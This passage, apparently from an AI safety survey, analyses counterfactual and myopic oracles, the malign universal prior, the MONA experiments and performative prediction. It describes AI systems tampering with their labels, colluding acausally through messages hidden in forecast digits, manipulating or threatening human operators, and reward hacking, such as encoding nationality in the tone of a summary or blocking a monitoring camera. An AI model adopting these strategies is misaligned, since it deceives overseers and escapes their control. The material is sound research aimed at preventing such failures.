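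Dai asked whether the risk wouldn't be much smaller if the answer sat in a memory buffer until the independent label arrived. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network, won't optimise for tampering. In ordinary supervised learning, each adjustment reduces the distance between the model's output and a label that the calculation treats as fixed, so training doesn't reward the model for altering the label or the grading machine. This reply is weaker for an oracle that learns from reward by trial and error, as Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, because that training would reinforce a successful hack.

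Christiano's reply doesn't rule out that training could produce a tampering system by accident, a case of inner misalignment. Dai described two models that training might produce. One tries to minimise the actual distance between its answer and the label, while the other tries to minimise the number that the grading machine reports. They behave identically in every episode without tampering, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by their training scores and would have to look inside the models. If the second kind tampered successfully, its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would fall to zero and training would stop correcting it.

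The oracle answers before the random draw, so an answer written to exploit a flaw in the grader would reach human readers 99 times in 100, and somebody might notice the exploit. But an oracle that could interfere with the computer it runs on might not need to put anything suspicious in the answer.

Dai then saw that even the first model isn't safe. Its goal is to match its answer to the label, which it could achieve by changing the label. An oracle that forecasts a profit of 6 could break out of its computer and make the company earn 6. The designers need a system that minimises its real error while ignoring any influence it has on the label. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could reliably produce it. This property is a form of consequence-blindness, and it matters for modern prediction models as well as oracles.

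### When a hostile AI controls the label

Even a grader that works correctly takes its label from the world, and somebody may gain control of the part of the world that supplies it. Dai calls this reward takeover and gives an unfriendly government as one example of who might do it. Armstrong and others worry most about an AI that doesn't exist yet doing it.

Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price two days ahead, and a hostile AI will appear tomorrow and take over the market. If the oracle's forecast stays hidden, the AI can set the price to match it and give the oracle a perfect score. In return, the AI requires the forecast to contain a message, perhaps in the last few digits, that would lead anyone who read it to build the hostile AI a day earlier. An oracle that foresees this offer maximises its score by including the message. The forecast is almost always shown to people, and the message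 then leads them to build the hostile AI early.

The oracle in this story is perfectly myopic, because it receives its reward within its own episode. If another oracle had made a forecast the day before, the hostile AI could offer it the same deal, because the AI's earlier arrival would now fall within that forecast's two days. A chain of such deals can only bring forward a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway.

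For this to work, the hostile AI must make a sacrifice in the world where nobody read the message so that AIs like it benefit in the world where people did. Not every AI would agree to that. Designers can also make the bargain harder by asking only about the next few minutes, which leaves a hostile AI little time to take over and do its part. After any erasure, they can stop using oracles until the date the hidden forecast was about, and compensate customers from an insurance fund. That breaks the chain, though a single step remains possible.

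Restricting the oracle to coarse answers also helps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI takes control within a month, and the oracle may say only whether a research project has more than a 20% chance of success. The hostile AI can shift that probability by about one percentage point at most. A "yes" therefore still means that the project has more than a 19% chance if no such AI appears, and a "no" means that it has at most a 21% chance. The hostile AI can change the answer when the probability is close to 20%, but it can't use a yes or no to send instructions for building itself.

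### The oracle that might be in a simulation

The party in control of the label might instead be outside our world altogether. An argument by Christiano concerns the universal prior, an idealised starting point for prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations. It considers every computer program that prints a given string of data *x* and adds up their weights:

$$P(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

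Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next observation, we compare the total weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation. Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that this apparently neutral method might give strangers control over some of its predictions.

Several programs could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then finds the person in it. The second may receive more weight, because the formula favors short programs regardless of running time, and the universe's starting conditions may have a shorter description than those of one room. A third simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve and simulate ours. If that program is short enough, its predictions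 receive considerable weight, and the beings in it decide what those predictions are.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with intelligent life. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, takes only a few bytes in a suitable language. By comparison, Xu estimates that it takes a million bytes or more to pick out a particular important decision in our universe.

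The beings can also concentrate their efforts on predictions that someone will act on, since they have no reason to be accurate elsewhere. Xu estimates that they care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. If they care about one universe in a million, this concentration increases their weight on the decisions they care about by a factor of a billion, which has the same effect as shortening their program by about 30 bits.

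A counterfactual oracle can fail if it thinks it is probably in a simulation where the simulators supply correct labels for years and then, after one important question, supply a label of their own choosing. It answers that question with whatever it expects the simulators to reward. If it is actually in our world, people read that answer and act on it. Hiding answers at random doesn't prevent this, because the oracle suspects that the simulators choose the label in the episodes where its answer stays hidden.

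One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that nobody has to write the cheating into the program. The program specifies a universe, and the beings who evolve there work out for themselves that predicting accurately now will gain them influence later. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that a single simple universe may dominate any given decision, or that a hundred equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1% and share the gains on average.

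*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a further, technical difficulty. No computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the beings inside these programs can't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense of "use". They would have to influence people who use an approximation, and it isn't clear that the argument still works in that case.

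In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, after previously thinking it simply wrong. The universal prior ignores that any predictor must run on some physical machine. It therefore assigns low probability to its data coming from a sensor on a robot rather than from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers explains this more simply. Wyeth compares this reasoning to the argument that God must exist because otherwise you would be unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock.

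Still, Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have a great deal of computing power and inhabitants who care very much about worlds they will never visit. Even then, their hypothesis loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. A commenter on the essay added that if the prior is limited to programs below a certain length and running time, its total excess error still can't exceed the length in bits of any accurate program it considers. Another commenter replied that this bound doesn't rule out a predictor that is right for years and wrong once, at the moment that matters.

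The argument doesn't apply well to the neural networks that companies train now. These networks perform a limited amount of computation for each answer, so they can't contain a universe, and their training doesn't weigh explanations by program length alone. A weaker worry still applies, which is that a very capable oracle might conclude by ordinary reasoning that somebody is probably simulating it, and then give answers meant to please them.

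Such an oracle might set up the simulations itself. Ofer, a commenter on Dai's essay, imagined one that arranges for many copies of itself to run in conditions where the answer is sure to score well, so that it is probably one of those copies. Christiano replied that training penalises this behaviour if it occurs in training episodes, which makes it another case of inner misalignment.

### Two oracles that help each other

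Armstrong's *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how two counterfactual oracles can escape without any outside party. Each oracle earns a reward only when its own answer stays hidden, so it loses no reward if it uses the episodes where people read its answer to help the other oracle.

In a later version, each oracle chooses between an honest message and a manipulative one. If people read a manipulative message, they end up building a hostile AI, which gives the other oracle a high reward provided its hidden message was also manipulative. To do this, the AI only has to control the quantity that the other oracle was forecasting, so it doesn't need to let either oracle out of its box.

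Let each oracle have an independent erasure probability of ε. Let *G* be the reward the first oracle gains from collusion when people read the second oracle's message, and *L* the reward it loses when both messages stay hidden and its manipulative message turns out to be a worse forecast. Compared with both being honest, mutual collusion changes the first oracle's reward like this:

| First oracle's message | Second oracle's message | Probability | Change in first oracle's reward |
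|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Read | ε(1 − ε) | +*G* |
| Hidden | Hidden | ε² | −*L* |
| Read | Either | 1 − ε | 0 |

The expected change is ε(1 − ε)*G* − ε²*L*. Dividing by ε shows that collusion pays when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G>\varepsilon L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{G}{L}>\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The gain need only exceed 1/99 of the loss when ε = 0.01, but it must exceed the whole loss when ε = 0.5. Rare erasures therefore allow a smaller gain to make collusion worthwhile, and they also slow training. More frequent erasures would help with both problems, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for.

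The loss can be tiny if the oracle hides its message in the least significant digits of its forecasts. Suppose the oracle gives a long list of forecasts, each with an expected squared error of 1 if honest, and the message shifts each one by 0.01. If no hostile AI appears, this adds 0.0001 to the expected squared error of each forecast, whether or not people read the other oracle's message. A hostile AI that makes every forecast come true would remove the entire error. At ε = 0.01, collusion therefore lowers the expected error if a message that people read has more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing such an AI in time. That chance may still be hard to reach, because the AI has to seize control before the forecasts fall due, and the number of digits people accept limits how much the message can contain.

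Running only one oracle doesn't fully solve the problem. If that oracle suspects that others exist, it can write a message that leads to an AI that searches for them and rewards those that sent the same kind of message. A commenter on Armstrong's sketch worried that this might affect even an oracle asked about tomorrow's weather, since an oracle that knows little about its surroundings can't be sure it is alone.

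### What the oracles believe about each other's choices

Whether the oracles collude depends on how they make decisions. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, summarizes two decision theories. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Functional decision theory recommends the output of one's decision procedure that has the best effects across every instance of that procedure. The paper illustrates the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that follows causal decision theory betrays, because its choice can't affect the other player's. Two agents who know that they both follow functional decision theory cooperate, because they run the same procedure and will therefore make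 the same choice.

Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is rational. In a review of functional decision theory, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a puzzle with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box. Schwarz holds that a player who can see the money should take both boxes, since this always brings $1,000 more. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that people disposed to take one box usually leave with $1 million. An oracle's safety depends more on which kind of reasoning training produces than on which side is right.

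A causal oracle that expects the other oracle to be honest has no reason to collude, since a manipulative message would make its forecast worse. Two functional oracles instead compare joint honesty with joint collusion, and choose collusion whenever the inequality above holds.

The simple remedy is to build a causal oracle, but somebody else may build a functional one. If the two can inspect each other's code, the functional oracle can commit to sending the manipulative message. The causal oracle then takes this commitment as a fact about the world, so it does better by sending its own manipulative message and collecting the reward.

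Armstrong's proposed fix combines the two theories. The oracle first supposes that it will give some default output, such as a blank page, and that every copy or simulation of it will do the same. From this it works out what the other oracle will do. It then holds the other's behaviour fixed and chooses its own best answer by causal reasoning. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ give each oracle's best response to a message from the other, and ∅ is the default, the oracle's output is

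$$o_1=r_1\big(r_2(\varnothing)\big)$$

In the collusion game, the second oracle gains nothing by helping a partner that sends a blank page, so its best response is to be honest. The first oracle's best response to an honest message is also to be honest, so the two don't collude.

Armstrong warns that the oracle acts on a false picture of the world, because a second oracle that can follow its reasoning will respond to what it actually says, not to the blank page. This does no harm in the collusion game, but it leads to poor choices in other games. For instance, the oracle would betray an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong also warns that the oracle would therefore try to design a successor that reasons differently, so the designers have to make sure that training or self-modification doesn't remove the safeguard.

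The second oracle can also pretend that its manipulative message is inevitable. An earlier AI might have built that oracle so that it can send no other message. The first oracle would then have to trace the choice back to the earlier AI and work out what that AI would have done if it had expected no deal.

The method also requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. An oracle that doesn't know may look for the policy that would be best for all the systems it might be, which brings back the reasoning the fix was meant to exclude. Armstrong suggested telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, answering this question, and that it should behave accordingly even if it isn't. A critic replied that a distant simulator could include the same instruction in its simulations. An oracle produced by ordinary large-scale training would have no special reason to favour our box over the simulated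 ones.

Whether low-bandwidth oracles collude depends on their timing as well as their decision theory. If they answer in turn and each can see the previous answers, even causal oracles may collude, because each predicts that the next will finish the dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend settling each oracle's reward before the next one begins. Another option is to have causal oracles answer simultaneously and in isolation, which is also safe according to Armstrong's later analysis. Causal counterfactual oracles don't cooperate in this sequential way, because they get no reward when people read their answers.

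Two oracles might fail together without making any strategic choice. A commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes one that predicts share prices and another that predicts crop yields, each by simulating the world without itself. Suppose both forecasts encode the design of the same hostile AI. In the world that the crop oracle simulates, people read the share forecast and build the AI, which then arranges the harvest so that the yields encode its design. The crop forecast is therefore correct, and by the same reasoning so is the share forecast. This resembles the self-confirming profit of 10.5, but the answer is far worse than a number. Causal reasoning doesn't prevent it, because neither oracle reasons about the effects of its answer.

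The commenter's proposed fix resembles the first half of Armstrong's. Each oracle would search its simulation for every process with the same logical structure as itself, including other systems' attempts to predict it, and replace each one's output with a blank. The commenter compares this to simulating a world in which every calculation of the millionth digit of pi comes out as 7, so that even the mathematics books print a 7. The commenter admits that it may be hard to define formally which processes count as the same computation.

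## Can a system be made to care only about the present episode?

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles are safe only if they don't care what happens after the current episode. Suppose a counterfactual oracle did care about later episodes, and was graded only when its answer was erased before anyone read it, which happened 1% of the time. A manipulative answer would then have a 1% chance of lowering its score. The rest of the time, people would read the answer, and it might persuade them to release the oracle or ask it easier questions from then on. The scoring rule can't prevent this, because the oracle gains in later episodes.

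### What a short horizon rules out

Gaining power is usually an investment. Suppose the cup robot can spend ten minutes fetching the keys to the locked offices. The trip costs it five cups, but afterwards it collects one more cup every ten minutes than it otherwise would. Over the next *N* minutes, fetching the keys changes its total by

$$\frac{N-10}{10}-5$$

which is positive only if *N* is more than 60. A robot that counts its reward over a two-hour round will fetch the keys, and one that counts only the next half hour will leave them alone. But if the keys were hanging beside the first locked door, taking them would pay almost at once, and even a very short-sighted robot would do it.

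The strictest version sets the discount rate γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. *Open Problems in Myopia* calls such agents time-limited myopic and gives the example of a system that imitates a person. It would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier.

### The agent in the sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to leave, the agent gets zero reward for all remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens. Otherwise, the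 episode ends when it reaches a time limit.

The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode alone. It could persuade the operator to do something outside, but by the time the operator does it, the episode's rewards are final. The diagram of the system therefore has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards.

BoMAI learns how its surroundings work by considering a huge collection of world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward. It plans with whichever is currently the most probable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. The mentor does the exploring because an agent that explored on its own might try something disastrous to see whether it brought reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability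 of the mentor choosing the actions shrinks towards zero, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

This argument has a gap. The computer keeps the operator's reward in a memory cell, and the agent's world-model might treat the reward as either the number the operator typed or whatever number the cell contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that plans with the second model could see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting some outside process that later changes the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

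Their remedy is to penalise world-models that need a lot of memory during an episode. If a model uses ℓ memory cells while the episode is running, its starting weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Between episodes, a model can use any amount of memory. A model that tracks only the room during the episode, and updates its account of the outside world afterwards, should need fewer memory cells than one that has to track outside events to compute the reward. If β is 1/2, twenty more cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million. The model can make up for this only by predicting better.

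A world-model is benign, in the paper's sense, if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. The safety theorem is then

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big(\text{from some episode onwards, every chosen model is benign}\big)=1$$

With a severe enough penalty, the designers can make it as likely as they wish that the agent will eventually stop having ambitions outside the room. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates the agent considers, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer only suggestive evidence for the second assumption. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of game-like tasks, those in larger environments used more memory.

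The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this will take. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn very early that opening the door stops the reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody can build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

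### The operator is inside the room too

The theorem doesn't protect the operator. In an online discussion of the design, critics pointed out that the agent would manipulate the operator's mind if that brought the highest reward. Even in less extreme cases, the agent is rewarded for convincing the operator before the episode ends, and being correct helps only if the operator can tell. One critic imagined an operator asking whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If they do, saying so sends the operator out of the room and ends the reward, so the agent does better by saying no.

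The same critic thought it more than 90% likely that, if episodes and answers were long enough, the agent's best strategy would be hypnosis or persuasion with a similar effect. The agent might teach the operator a worldview in which it deserves full marks, which the operator might then spread outside. A defender of the design replied that nothing in the reward favours a catastrophe outside, so one could only happen by accident, and that making the operator adore the agent wouldn't teach them how to take over the world. A second person could also watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of manipulation. The critic was not reassured, because the more often people fix a form of manipulation and try again, the more likely they are to encounter one that does lasting damage.

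Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may deceive the operator, but they regard this as an ordinary fault that people can correct by trial and error. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the agent's last proposal. The critics answered that the agent would choose this argument for its persuasiveness too, so people would have to work through an ever-growing tree of arguments and counterarguments. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues note that the operator could defeat this threat by leaving and doing nothing, since the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator. This defence is good as long as the operator is still thinking clearly.

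### Planning only a few steps ahead

Holtman's short-horizon planner runs indefinitely and isn't confined to a locked room, but it looks only *N* steps ahead. At each step it works out the best plan for the next *N* steps, takes the first action and then plans again. Its supervisors therefore don't have to look for schemes that pay off only after more than *N* steps, and mistakes in the reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

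But the horizon moves forward with the agent. If the benefits of a new resource outweigh the effort of acquiring it within *N* steps, the agent acquires it and makes its next plan from a stronger position. Many such gains could add up to a lot of power without the agent planning for it. The agent also ignores any harm that occurs after its horizon. A robot that looks one hour ahead has no reason to avoid a spill that will ruin the floor overnight.

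### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

Many useful tasks require foresight, which a short-sighted system lacks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have an overseer supply it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. After each action the system receives an immediate reward, $r^I$, and an approval score, $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training then favours the action with the highest

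$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, also counts the rewards from all later steps. This can lead to multi-step reward hacking, where a system combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the present action.

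They compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards and approval scores. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, and the third used a simple agent on a grid.

| Task | Multi-step hack under ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them | Better programs, according to separate tests |
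| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decisions didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box |

The loan task shows how hard such a hack can be to detect. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered it. Instead, the model described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that difference in wording to decide. The researchers detected this by changing only the nationality on the applications, which greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not change the MONA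 model's.

MONA depends on approval that reflects the overseer's judgement rather than the actual results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval score. The hack came back because the system learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. If the overseer bases approval entirely on what happens over the full task, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

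However, a MONA system won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA system would be unlikely to find such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. It can still do better than imitation. If the approval score is the reward an expert could expect from the next step onwards, the system does at least as well as the expert. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought those systems were too weak to justify the loss in performance.

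MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the expected test cases and prints the right outputs. A shorter horizon doesn't always reduce reward or hacking, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could complete the first half of a hack by chance and then find the second half within its horizon.

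Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested the camera task with a trained model as the overseer. In the data released with the original work, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with a perfect overseer led to none. Heath replaced that overseer with two simple classifiers that estimated whether an action belonged to intended or hacked behaviour. The best run again produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The study was also a small pilot, with mostly one run per setting and about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

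### Training methods that reach across episodes

MONA leaves later rewards out of the quantity it optimises. Earlier experiments had shown that leaving them out doesn't always make a system short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can change their own future inputs, as a news recommender does when it changes what its readers like. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it, and they asked which training methods keep it hidden.

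In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but a full point less in the next round. An agent that counts only the present reward should therefore defect every time. Agents trained by a plain gradient method with γ set to 0 almost always did.

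The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated earlier now scored well because of it, so they were more likely to be copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner was still trained only on reward from the present episode. In a second test, learners had to predict two random numbers. Population-based training favoured those that predicted one number badly, because doing so made the other easier to predict in the next round.

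A population isn't always necessary. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with γ set to 0. During a long stretch of cooperation, cooperating mostly follows cooperating and earns a reward of 0, while during a long stretch of defection, defecting mostly follows defecting and earns −1/2. If the method averages over both periods, cooperation can look about as good as defection.

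Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings, but didn't work well in their larger simulation, a toy news service. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers.

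### Goals that outlast the episode

People have debated whether ordinary gradient descent has the same effect. One participant in a discussion of counterfactual oracles imagined a training method that scrambles a network after every failed episode and leaves it alone after every success. Each update depends only on the latest episode, but a network that goes unscrambled for long must be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps because it uses each episode to prepare for the next. He first thought that common training methods might work similarly, but withdrew the claim for gradient descent because the gradient from a single episode pushes the network away from anything that makes that episode worse, including sacrifices for later ones. His original argument still applies to evolutionary methods, and perhaps weakly to developers who train several models and keep the one they like best.

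This settles only what training rewards. Gradient descent corrects a long-range goal only if the goal lowers the reward in the present episode, and the cup robot's goal of having a full dishwasher every night may not lower it. Such a goal may be simpler to learn because it doesn't need an end date. Reinforcement learning also teaches a system to value later steps within an episode, and the system may keep valuing later steps beyond the end of the episode, since that boundary exists only in the training program. Those who expect gradient descent to produce myopic systems reply that it would keep reducing far-sightedness until none was left. That seems right only as long as far-sightedness lowers the reward.

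In one scenario, far-sightedness would raise the reward. Suppose training has left the robot with a preference for cups from the top floor. If it cares only about tonight, it neglects the other floors, and training corrects the preference. If it cares about future nights and understands how training works, it collects cups from every floor so that training won't change its preference. This gets it more reward tonight, so gradient descent could favour far-sightedness. That depends on far-sightedness being an easier change to make than correcting the preference, and nobody knows whether it is.

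In a 2020 essay against myopic training, Richard Ngo argued that using an overseer's approval as the reward can bring long-range goals back in. If the overseer approves of actions for their long-term effects, a system can score well by predicting those effects and acting on its predictions. A defender of approval replied that most simple reward functions make power useful, while approval does so only if the overseer thinks seeking power is right, so small errors in approval are less dangerous. Both accepted that myopic training does not necessarily produce a system that thinks myopically.

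Carlsmith concludes in *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after the episode, even if the training episodes are short. This is a concern for MONA, which rewards single steps for their long-term value. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, and they warn that a model may attempt such hacks for other reasons.

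## Can a modern model be trained only to predict, with no stake in the outcome?

Even a perfectly myopic predictor can have an incentive to influence the world, because people's reactions to its answer may change the event that determines its score. A consequence-blind predictor lacks this incentive because it ignores the effects of a prediction when choosing it. Counterfactual oracles try to remove the incentive by hiding some answers. A more ambitious plan is to train a model that never acquires a stake in the outcome, and then let people read all its predictions.

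Rubi and Johannes, who introduced the term "consequence-blindness", distinguish it from describing a counterfactual world. A person who says whether Harry Potter could beat Superman is describing a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends. A system could likewise describe a world where nobody reads its forecast and still choose the forecast for its effect on real readers, so its safety depends on how it chooses the forecast.

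Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones where everybody is dead or under the control of a hostile AI. They also make the milder conjecture that a self-confirming forecast usually has to look good to its readers, because otherwise they would act to prevent the outcome. But this protection fails in a market crash, where each person who expects the others to sell has reason to sell too.

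### Two forecasters with the same record

Suppose developers train two models on ten years of records from a village shop. For each week, the models forecast on Monday the chance that the shop will run out of flour. Nobody read any forecasts during those ten years, so the forecasts couldn't affect the outcome. One model, the reporter, outputs its estimate of that chance. The other, the score-seeker, outputs whichever forecast has the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest estimate also had the best expected score in those weeks, so the two models give the same answer for every week, and more training on the records won't distinguish them.

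Now the shop posts the forecast on its door. In an ordinary week the chance of a shortage is 30%, and a notice of 30% doesn't change how anyone shops. A notice of 80% makes people stock up, and the shop then runs out in 80% of such weeks. Rubi and Johannes use these two self-confirming forecasts to show how the two kinds of model differ. An accurate forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.16 at 80%. The score-seeker forecasts 80% because the expected error is lower. The reporter has no preference between the two, and if it reasons from ordinary weeks it forecasts 30%.

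Checking accuracy after deployment wouldn't expose the score-seeker, because shortages follow its notices 80% of the time, as it forecasts, and it scores better than the reporter. The only sign of trouble is that the shop runs out much more often.

Other policies also fit the same records. A model that maximises its total accuracy over all future questions would gain by steering people to ask many easy ones, while one that minimises its total error would do better if they stopped asking. A model that acts to make its forecasts come true might, given the chance, cut the shop's flour order after predicting a shortage. The records contain no such chance, so training can't correct the tendency.

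Rubi and Johannes think training may well favour the reporter, because the score-seeker must do all the reporter's work plus an extra calculation that gains nothing in training. That is a reasonable guess, but they know of no training method that makes consequence-blindness more likely. Developers could try to remove every trace of the model's existence from its knowledge, but a capable model might infer that it exists even from the fact that machines can make predictions.

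### What a scoring rule can guarantee

Developers could instead train on weeks when people did read the forecast, using a scoring rule that makes honesty pay even then. Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how far this can succeed. Let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast *p*. For a yes-or-no event, a smooth proper scoring rule gives an expected score of

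$$G(p)+G'(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big)$$

where *G* curves upwards, a general form that the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery set out in 2007. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

The left side is the forecast's error, and *f*′(*p*) measures how strongly the forecast affects the event. The error is zero if the forecast has no influence, and otherwise only where *G*′ is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the public's reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

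Under the squared-error rule, the right side becomes *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½), which pushes forecasts away from 50%. Suppose 60% is the only self-confirming forecast, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. The forecaster then scores best by forecasting 65%, although the true chance is 61.25%, because making the event slightly more predictable improves the score by more than the small error lowers it.

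For events with two outcomes, designers can reduce the error by setting $G(p)=e^{kp}$. The error is then *f*′(*p*)/*k*, so a large enough *k* makes it as small as they want. But a large *k* also makes the penalties for mistakes very uneven. If each point in the forecast moves the true chance by half a point, keeping errors to at most one percentage point requires *k* = 50. This value penalizes a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. A model trained this way might learn very little about the cases with light penalties. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has the same problem.

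Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. Some error can remain under any proper scoring rule, and it grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. The team also simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts over five outcomes, using the squared-error rule. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The team calculated the best forecasts directly, without using trained models.

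If several forecasts are self-confirming, accuracy also doesn't determine which future the forecaster brings about. The exponential rule favours the self-confirming forecast with the highest probability, so the shop's forecaster would still post 80%.

Other proposals change what the scoring rule rewards or what the forecaster must report. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and builds a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* extends ordinary scoring rules to conditional forecasts, which state how likely an outcome is if some other fact holds.

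Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that ignore the forecast's influence. The trainer holds the public's last reaction fixed, finds the best forecast for it, publishes that forecast and repeats. In suitable conditions, this settles on an honest forecast. In the shop example, a forecast that started at 30% or 80% would stay there. The starting point may be a poor way to choose between futures, but the model isn't choosing one to improve its score.

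### The Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his research organisation, LawZero, want to build a model that has no stake in the outcome from the start. Their 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the observed data, and a question-answering part uses them to calculate the probability of an answer. According to the proposal, such a system can only calculate probabilities, has no persistent goals and doesn't act to bring about a preferred state of the world.

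In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain the claim by dividing agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. By their definition, a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a model that simply fits a collection of text has no goal. They add that developers can easily give such a model goals through further training or the software around it.

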